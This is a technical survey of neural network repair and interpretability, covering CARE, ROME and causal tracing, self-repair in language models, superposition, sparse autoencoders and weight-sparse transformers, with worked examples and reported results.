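In NNrepair's experiments, repairing the last layer usually corrected more errors than repairing an inner layer. For the foggy digits, though, the inner layer is the better choice if the developer cares most about clean images, and the last layer is better if the foggy ones matter more. The two kinds of repair also used different numbers of weights and different inputs, and Usman and colleagues report whichever way of combining the experts did best on the test images. The two backdoors came from 600 training images to which the experimenters had added a white square. Repairing the last layer of the MNIST network removed just over half of the errors on images with the square, without any change to those training images.

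A proof that a layer cannot be repaired is stronger evidence, but only about where the network can be repaired. In the collision-avoidance network, PRDNN found a repair only in the last of seven layers, which rules out the other six as repair sites for that requirement. The requirement was stricter than the safety rule, though. The rule allows either of two instructions to the pilot, but a choice between two is not a linear constraint, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required the one that the original network already scored higher. Another layer might have been repairable under the full rule. Even if none was, training could have introduced the problem in an early layer whose weights alone cannot be changed enough to correct it.

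Side effects also depend on the type of network. Nawas and colleagues repaired the last layer of four image classifiers using the same 2,000 images. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed in the two vision transformers, but fell by 1.03 points in VGG19 and by 11.28 in ResNet152. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Researchers have proposed repairing at least three different parts of vision transformers. PRoViT changes the last layer, and RepTran changes the feed-forward part. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2025) argues for the attention part because it influences predictions more strongly, although, as with single weights, influence alone does not show that a part is at fault.

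## Intervening on neurons to find causes

An intervention is temporary, unlike a repair, which permanently changes a network's weights. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites one neuron's activation with a chosen value, and lets the later layers compute the output as usual. If the output differs from the normal run on the same input, the new value caused the difference, because the experimenter changed nothing else.

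In the earlier animal classifier example, the neuron that responds to blur is active on most of the failures, but silencing it corrects none of them, because blur causes both the neuron's activity and the errors. Medical researchers face the same problem when age affects both who takes a medicine and who recovers.

Causal analysis uses the *do*-operator to distinguish setting a value from observing it. E[y | x = 0] is the average of y over the inputs on which x happens to be 0, while E[y | do(x = 0)] is the average of y when someone sets x to 0 on every input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, explain that the intervention replaces the function that normally computes x with a constant, so the neuron no longer depends on earlier layers, but later layers still depend on it. They add that the usual difficulties of causal research are reversed in neural networks, because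 the researcher knows every connection exactly and can rerun the network at will, but the network has an enormous number of parts, most with no obvious meaning.

### CARE: ranking neurons by their causal effect

CARE, the repair method in *Causality-based Neural Network Repair*, treats the network as a causal model in which each neuron is a variable whose value follows from the neurons in the layer before. For a variable with two values, such as whether a patient takes a medicine (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), the *average causal effect* on an outcome y is the average of y when x is set to 1 minus the average when x is set to 0. A neuron can take any value, so CARE sets it to a chosen value β and uses only the average of y under that intervention.

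```
medicine:  average causal effect = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]
neuron:    CARE's score          = E[y | do(x = β)]
```

The variable y measures the unwanted behaviour. In a backdoored network, y is the score for the attacker's target category. In an unfair network, y is the gap between the scores of two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. CARE holds a neuron at a value β and averages y over many sampled inputs.

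If the comparison is with the normal network, the second average is the same for every neuron, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking. The choice of β does. With β at zero, a high score means the unwanted behaviour stays strong without the neuron, so the neuron either suppresses the behaviour or has no effect on it. With β far above the usual range, a high score points to neurons that produce the behaviour. The paper does not give the value CARE uses.

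Like this score, a gradient describes an intervention, but a much smaller one. It gives the effect of changing the neuron very slightly while everything before it stays the same. The CARE paper argues for the score on the grounds that gradients capture only statistical correlation, which understates what they measure. The score and the gradient can disagree when a small change does nothing and a large one switches a later neuron on.

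After scoring, CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and looks for better weights by *particle swarm optimisation*, which imitates flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each of 20 particles is a list of values for the selected neurons' weights. In each round, a particle keeps 80% of its previous movement and adds two random pulls, one towards the best values it has found so far and one towards the best that any particle has found. The search minimises

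```
(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)
```

so a larger α protects accuracy. The developers set α separately for each repair, from 0.1 to 0.8.

In CARE's running example, a network predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Women's and men's chances of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points, and the developers wanted a gap below 1 point. CARE scored all the neurons in two minutes, selected 13 and stopped searching after 17 rounds. The gap fell to 0.7 points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

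### What CARE repaired

The developers tested CARE on nine networks. Three predicted income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing, and the goal was to make them fairer. Three were image classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a small white square, and CARE used a reconstruction of the square to repair them. The other three belonged to the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and each broke one safety rule.

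CARE cut the success rate of the backdoors from over 98% to under 1%. A collision-avoidance network that had broken its rule in 10,000 sampled situations broke it in under 1% of them after the repair, and 10,000 correct answers stayed correct. Unfairness fell by 62% on average, with reductions ranging from 28% to 99%.

To find out how much the causal scores contributed, the developers ran the same search on other choices of neurons. The table averages the results they give for each network. (Their text gives some different averages, such as 47.6% for random neurons across all tasks, where the individual results come to 44.5%.)

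| | CARE's neurons | Neurons with steepest gradients | Random neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness removed | 61.9% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy lost while removing it | 1.5 points | 17.8 points | 11.8 points | 20.1 points |
| Backdoor successes removed | 99.5% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
| Safety violations removed | 99.8% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 74.2% |

Changing randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than changing CARE's neurons did, but it lowered accuracy about eight times as much. The causal scores helped there by selecting neurons that the search could change without much loss of accuracy. CARE's neurons worked far better than any alternative on the backdoors and the safety rules. The comparison with searching over all neurons is less informative, because the developers gave that search no more time than CARE's and it had not finished.

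For a backdoor, y is the score of the target category, and the developers allow clean images as inputs. A neuron that raises that score for every image would then rank high even if the attack had not changed it. The ranking alone may therefore mix such neurons with those that respond to the trigger, although accuracy hardly changed after the repairs, which suggests that the swarm corrected for this.

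CARE also did better than two of the constraint-based tools. It removed 99.9% of backdoor successes on two networks, where NNrepair removed 19.3%. On the collision-avoidance networks, it removed 99.6% of violations and PRDNN removed 97.4%, though PRDNN did slightly less damage. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), a review, describes a successor to CARE, CCBR, that uses counterfactuals. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports that SHARPEN beat CARE by up to 5.78% on adversarial examples. In *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) identified faulty neurons with a probe and found that other repair methods improved when they used the same neurons.

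### When two neurons carry the same signal

CARE sets one neuron at a time, so it can miss the cause of a failure. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer whenever y, the larger of two activations A and B, is above 0.5. The same input feature drives both neurons, so both are 1 whenever the network fails. Setting either neuron to 0 leaves y at 1, and the network still fails.

| Intervention | A | B | y | Does the network fail? |
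|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

When two neurons can each cause a failure on their own, each appears harmless because the failure disappears only if both are silenced. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. In *preemption*, a related pattern, one cause keeps another from operating, so removing the first can let the second take over.

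A different value of β could show that A matters here, since setting A to 2 raises y to 2. But deleting A would not remove the failure. Testing pairs of neurons would solve this case, but not one with three such neurons, and the number of pairs grows quickly with network size. CARE's smallest network has 139 neurons, which form 9,591 pairs, while its largest has 107,595, which form about 5.8 billion.

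Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The attention part of a transformer has several *heads*, which each move information between words. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and three heads contribute heavily to this prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John". Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

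Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to tell from a useless component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time. The method takes only a few runs per head, but it requires knowing the main heads first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

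### Later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a language model with seven billion parameters can compensate when an earlier layer is removed. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred word had lost. A later attention layer took over some of the removed layer's work, and they call this the Hydra effect. In addition, some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

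Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of selected facts. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct word's score with how much the score falls without it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found such compensation across model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes more than offsetting the removal. Possibly 30% of it came from a step that rescales the activations before the final scores are computed. Removing a head usually makes the summed activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow.

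Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They also argue that nothing switches on when a component is removed. They studied four language models that judged whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons in steps. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron's value unchanged, −1 gives it the value it would have on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

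Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 responded along a straight line:

```
contribution to the verdict = own + γ × dose
```

For 52 of the components γ was negative, so they worked against the main neurons. A component's contribution is own + γ × dose, so if own is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 at the normal dose of 1, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compares only the normal run with a dose of 0 sees the contribution change from negative to positive and concludes that a backup has switched on, although the component follows the same rule at every dose. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues tested the GPT-2 heads too, and seven of the ten they could test behaved this way. The straight line holds only between −1 and +1, and their main evidence comes from a single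 kind of task.

The two accounts propose different mechanisms, but both imply that removing one component can understate its normal contribution. The experiments looked at correct answers, or at least the ones the model preferred, but neither explanation depends on the answer being correct. A wrong answer would therefore probably also persist after its main cause was removed, so a small effect from removing a neuron is poor evidence that the neuron didn't cause the failure.

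### The choice of replacement value

To remove a neuron's contribution, an experimenter has to replace its activation with another value, commonly zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input. Rushing and Nanda compared all three on one attention head and got different results. Replacing the head's output with zero could even raise the score of the correct word when the head had been supporting it. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, each choice is a different dose, and the dose for each choice also varies from prompt to prompt.

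Replacing a neuron's activation with a value that never occurs in normal operation can give misleading results. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 3 and 5, and a neuron in the next layer outputs 2 minus this activation, or zero if that is negative. The second neuron therefore always outputs zero. If the experimenter sets the first neuron to 0, the second outputs 2 and may change the network's answer. The experimenter then measures a large effect through a connection that normally has no influence. Replacing the activation with its average, say 3.8, would leave the second neuron at zero.

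Setting a neuron to its average value can also be unsafe, because if it normally rises and falls with another neuron, the change can create a combination of activations that the network never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly, and mentions experiments that multiply activations by up to 15. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is. The paper tests ways of detecting the problem by adding such pathways to a real model, so that the interventions that succeed for the wrong reason are known.

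Replacing a neuron's activation with another value shows how much that replacement changes the output on the inputs tested. The experiment shows that the neuron's normal activity caused the failure only if the replacement fairly represents the network without that activity. Zero is a reasonable replacement for a developer who plans to delete the neuron, as in pruning, because the experiment then matches the repair.

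### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Language models allow a sharper test of whether interventions show where to make a repair, because researchers have traced individual facts and then edited the same ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their locating method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

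1. In the clean run, they record every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, for one word and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's tracing effect.

This method tests whether restoring a component helps a broken network recover, whereas the usual intervention removes a component from a working one. Over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers up to 1.6. Meng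 and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second set of weights in one such layer as a lookup table. The input to these weights is a key that stands for the subject, and the output is a value that stands for what the model associates with it. ROME computes the key k by averaging the layer's activations for the subject after 50 random pieces of text. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing its description of what the subject is. Finally, it changes the weights W so that the key produces the new value:

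```
new W = W + (v − W k) × (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)
```

The matrix C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse directs the change away from them, so that other facts are disturbed less. Without C, the formula gives the smallest change that produces the new value. In the two-number example of a last-layer repair, with weights (0.5, 0.2), input (1, 2) and a target score of 1.4, it adds (0.1, 0.2) to the weights, the same change the solver found.

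Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Across 7,500 edits, the new answer became more likely than the true one every time, and 96.4% of the time when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was still the more likely one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. With ordinary training on the new fact at one layer instead of ROME, that figure was 40.4%.

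Meng and colleagues also edited facts at every layer and word position. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. The team took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored.

### Testing the link fact by fact

Average tracing effects can hide differences between facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the feed-forward layers and applied ROME separately at nine layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

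The rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If the new answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 out of 0.98, or 0.5. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict.

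| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores, and that adding the tracing effect explained another 0.1 percentage points. This result calls for some caution because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, and where nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to explain. But the study reached the same conclusion with scores for reworded prompts and for similar subjects, on GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset.

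*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tried to make the editing task more like causal tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer even when the subject was noisy, as in tracing's corrupted run. It tested these tasks with ROME and three other editing methods, including one that trained five neighbouring layers. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest for the task with the noisy subject, but even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

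Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override the contributions of several others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, citing evidence that transformers tolerate changes in layer order. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, which makes their own explanation surprising, and they do not resolve this conflict.

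They still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the last part of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other words. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to edit the model to change its answer. For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the edited layer held the fact.

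### Later tests

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make the last point for truthfulness. They picked the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed shift to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

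The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead of using a fixed shift. Random heads then worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training the weights behind every head. Of 24 random heads they tried individually, five matched the full training, and none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones particularly well.

The result also matters for repair methods that use random neurons as a control. Random neurons may fail because they can't produce the right behaviour, or because the search was too weak to find the right values for them. CARE's advantage over random neurons on backdoors, 99.5% against 6.4%, is too large to dismiss, but it was measured with one search method and limited search time. Training the random neurons as thoroughly as Wang and Veitch trained their random heads would show how much of the gap remains.

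More recent studies of fact editing give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in the words of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were almost exactly those where editing worked best (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the discrepancy is not due to a flaw specific to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits.

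These positive results come from comparing layers across many facts, as Meng and colleagues did, so they are compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding. Tracing can indicate which layers are generally good for editing without indicating which is best for a particular fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) shows how much the best layer can vary between facts. For edits made in English to a Llama model, the layer where the change carried over most closely to Hindi ranged from 4 to 24, and the most common best layer was best for only 27 of 82 facts. However, this measures how well an edit transfers between languages, not whether it succeeds in English.

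Tracing is usually a better way to choose which layers to edit than guessing, but other methods have done better. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that choosing layers by causal mediation, the type of analysis behind tracing, worked better than choosing them at random, and that a gradient method worked better than both. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. On its stricter test of whether edits generalise, always using the last three layers scored 70.9, tracing scored 75.0, and choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. All three scored between 94.8 and 96.0 on whether the edit itself succeeded.

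Researchers can also compare editing positions directly, without tracing. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) used this comparison to choose which part of the model to train, and its method outperformed leading editing methods in tests with up to 100,000 edits and on models of up to 72 billion parameters. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing later layers can work better than editing early ones, but still lists the question of where transformers store facts as an open problem.

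## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

The blur neuron in the animal photograph example responds to one thing, but many real neurons respond to several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on the image classifier ResNet50, in which one neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and they call the separate properties that a network represents, such as "contains lipstick", its *features*.

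### What a mixed neuron does to a ranking

Suppose a network fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs. All 50 contain a feature F, which occurs in 60 inputs altogether. An unrelated feature G occurs in 240 other inputs, none of which fail. The table compares a neuron that is active only on F with one that is active on both F and G.

| Neuron active on | Active on failures (of 50) | Active on successes (of 950) | Ochiai score |
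|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 50 | 10 | 0.91 |
| F and G | 50 | 250 | 0.41 |

Both neurons are active on every failure, but the mixed one scores less than half as much as the other. A third neuron that is active on only 15 failures and five successes would score 0.47 and rank above the mixed one. Tarantula penalises the mixing less, giving the first two neurons scores of 0.99 and 0.79.

If the developer finds the mixed neuron anyway and silences it, the change also affects the 240 inputs with G, none of which failed. The repair could therefore break many more answers than it fixes, even if it corrects all 50 failures.

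A network may also spread F thinly over many neurons. Each neuron's activation then changes only a little when F is present, and a method that records only whether each activation exceeds a threshold may miss the change.

### Storing more features than neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the *superposition* hypothesis. It holds that a layer represents each feature as a direction (a pattern of activations across many neurons), and that these patterns overlap, so the layer can represent more features than it has neurons.

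In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

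The pentagon works only if the features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. The network turns negative values into zero and can subtract a small constant to remove the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature registers as 0.62, which is harder to filter out.

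Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents superposition as a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model.

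Some of the apparent mixing may come from how researchers measure it. They count a language model's neuron as polysemantic if it is active for both a river bank and a financial bank, although it may only be responding to the word "bank". According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of the overlap that standard measures attribute to superposition comes from words with several meanings. Neurons that respond to such words still matter for repair because they make ROME's edits less selective.

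### Directions

If features are directions, a developer can try to remove a direction instead of a neuron. Suppose F adds 1 to each of neurons A and B, while G adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons. Half the sum of the two activations measures F alone, and subtracting that number from both neurons removes F.

| Input contains | A, B | Half the sum | A, B after removing F |
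|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| G | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| F and G | 2, 0 | 1 | 1, −1 |

Removing the direction leaves G intact, whereas silencing neuron A would have damaged it. In superposition, the directions overlap, so removing one feature's direction also weakens other features. In the pentagon, it leaves the feature's two neighbours at about 90% of their strength and the other two at about 35%. The overlaps can be much smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons.

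A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over inputs that contain the feature and subtract the average over inputs that don't. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 500 concepts, in which such directions detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, described next. The directions were less useful for changing behaviour. Using them to make a model write about a concept scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking the model to do so in the prompt scored 0.894.

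The developer also has to know which feature to look for. Comparing failing inputs with passing ones removes this requirement, but the resulting direction may include anything that correlates with failure, such as blur.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can propose features that nobody has named in advance. It is a small separate network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero on any given input. *Position* (2025), which includes an introduction to the method, describes a common version that adds a penalty for nonzero numbers to the copying error:

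```
features = E × activations + constants, with negative values set to zero
copy     = D × features
loss     = squared difference between activations and copy
           + λ × sum of features
```

Training sets the weights E and D. A larger λ forces more features to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. To remove a feature, they set it to zero and pass the changed activations to the next layer.

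Marks and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call SHIFT, to repair a classifier with a known fault. They trained it to tell professions apart using texts in which gender always matched the profession, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A causal analysis selected 67 features that influenced the answer in the language model Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person then inspected these features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives Shi and colleagues' figures for accuracy on the group of people for whom the classifier did worst.

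| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen features removed | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen features removed, final layer retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The random control shows that the choice of features mattered. Features also did better than neurons, but the experimenters set features to zero and neurons to their average, so the comparison changed the intervention as well as the unit. The person choosing the features knew that gender was the problem, but a developer facing an unexplained failure would not know the cause. Shi and colleagues add that nobody compared the result with removing a single direction for gender.

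*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) works more like fault localization. It looks for features that recur when a robot's control model behaves unreliably, then trains the model to forget them.

Other experiments remove concepts from image generators. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trained the autoencoder to tie each concept to one feature. This raised the average score for removing objects while preserving everything else to 91.51%, from 82.29% for an earlier autoencoder method. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) likewise improved removal by reducing the overlap between the features of different concepts.

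These removals can damage the images. Cassano and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found visible flaws in 43% to 61% of images after autoencoder-based removal, compared with 1% to 2% from the unmodified generators. For one method, they used the features only to find the affected parts of the image and replaced those parts by other means, which cut the rate from 57% to 16.3%. The features located the concept well enough, but changing them was a poor way to remove it. In language models, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that suppressing the chosen features does not always remove the behaviour completely.

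A more basic criticism is that the features may not be the network's own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built autoencoders in which they held the feature directions or activation patterns to random values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well people can interpret the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
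| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. People also see patterns easily. In an older experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, and in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction.

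The penalty on nonzero features can also distort the counts behind a suspiciousness score. Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word also encoded its first letter. If a network failed on S-words, the general feature would be inactive on some of the failures and rank too low.

### Components of the weights

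Most repair methods change weights, while an autoencoder describes activations. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on the grounds that what a network learns in training is stored in its weights, so its mechanisms should be found there.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each table of weights into many simple components, each of which detects one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output. Training adjusts the components to meet several requirements at once:

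- They must add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should be necessary on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.

The method enforces the last requirement by searching during training for the combination whose removal does the most damage. About 10,000 components remained in use across the model.

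Bushnaq and colleagues then hand-edited a component that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and almost nowhere else. They replaced its output direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. ROME's edits also pair one input direction with one output direction, but they add a new pair, whereas this edit changed an existing one.

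For comparison, they used a technique called LoRA to train a small add-on to the same weights. Trained on ten examples, the add-on disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model had components devoted to it. They suggest that manual edits could be useful where correctly labelled examples are scarce, as they often are after a failure.

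The components also do not meet the third requirement. In a search for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unnecessary components, the divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. A component that looks irrelevant to a failure may therefore still affect it in some combinations.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a control for such edits. It divides the share of an edit's effect that falls on the intended features by the same share for randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components targeted those features no better than random ones.

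*DV-Lens* (2026) edits selected parameters without splitting them into components, and its success varied widely by task. Editing up to 5% of the parameters removed a known fact in 61 of 66 cases, but steered the answer in only 28 and swapped it for another in 23. Removal is easier because damaging the parameters can be enough to erase a fact.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

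For each of 20 simple tasks, the team looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. Closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark took nine connections. Deleting the selected parts severely harmed performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

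In one model, this analysis predicted failures that were then confirmed. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Stray open brackets in a comment caused it to use two brackets where one was needed. Ordinary networks of similar ability also failed on long lists. A developer could trace these failures to a specific calculation, which a ranking of neurons would not identify.

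Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Some neurons in sparse models still have several functions, especially on harder tasks. The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translated activations between them. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark, but they call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

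### Behaviours that depend on few neurons

Some researchers doubt that neurons are such a poor unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice almost perfectly when the rest were held at their averages, and removing those 200 nearly destroyed it. It took about as many autoencoder features to get the same result.

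Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they measured the output of a feed-forward part, after its second set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly gave groups of neurons about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

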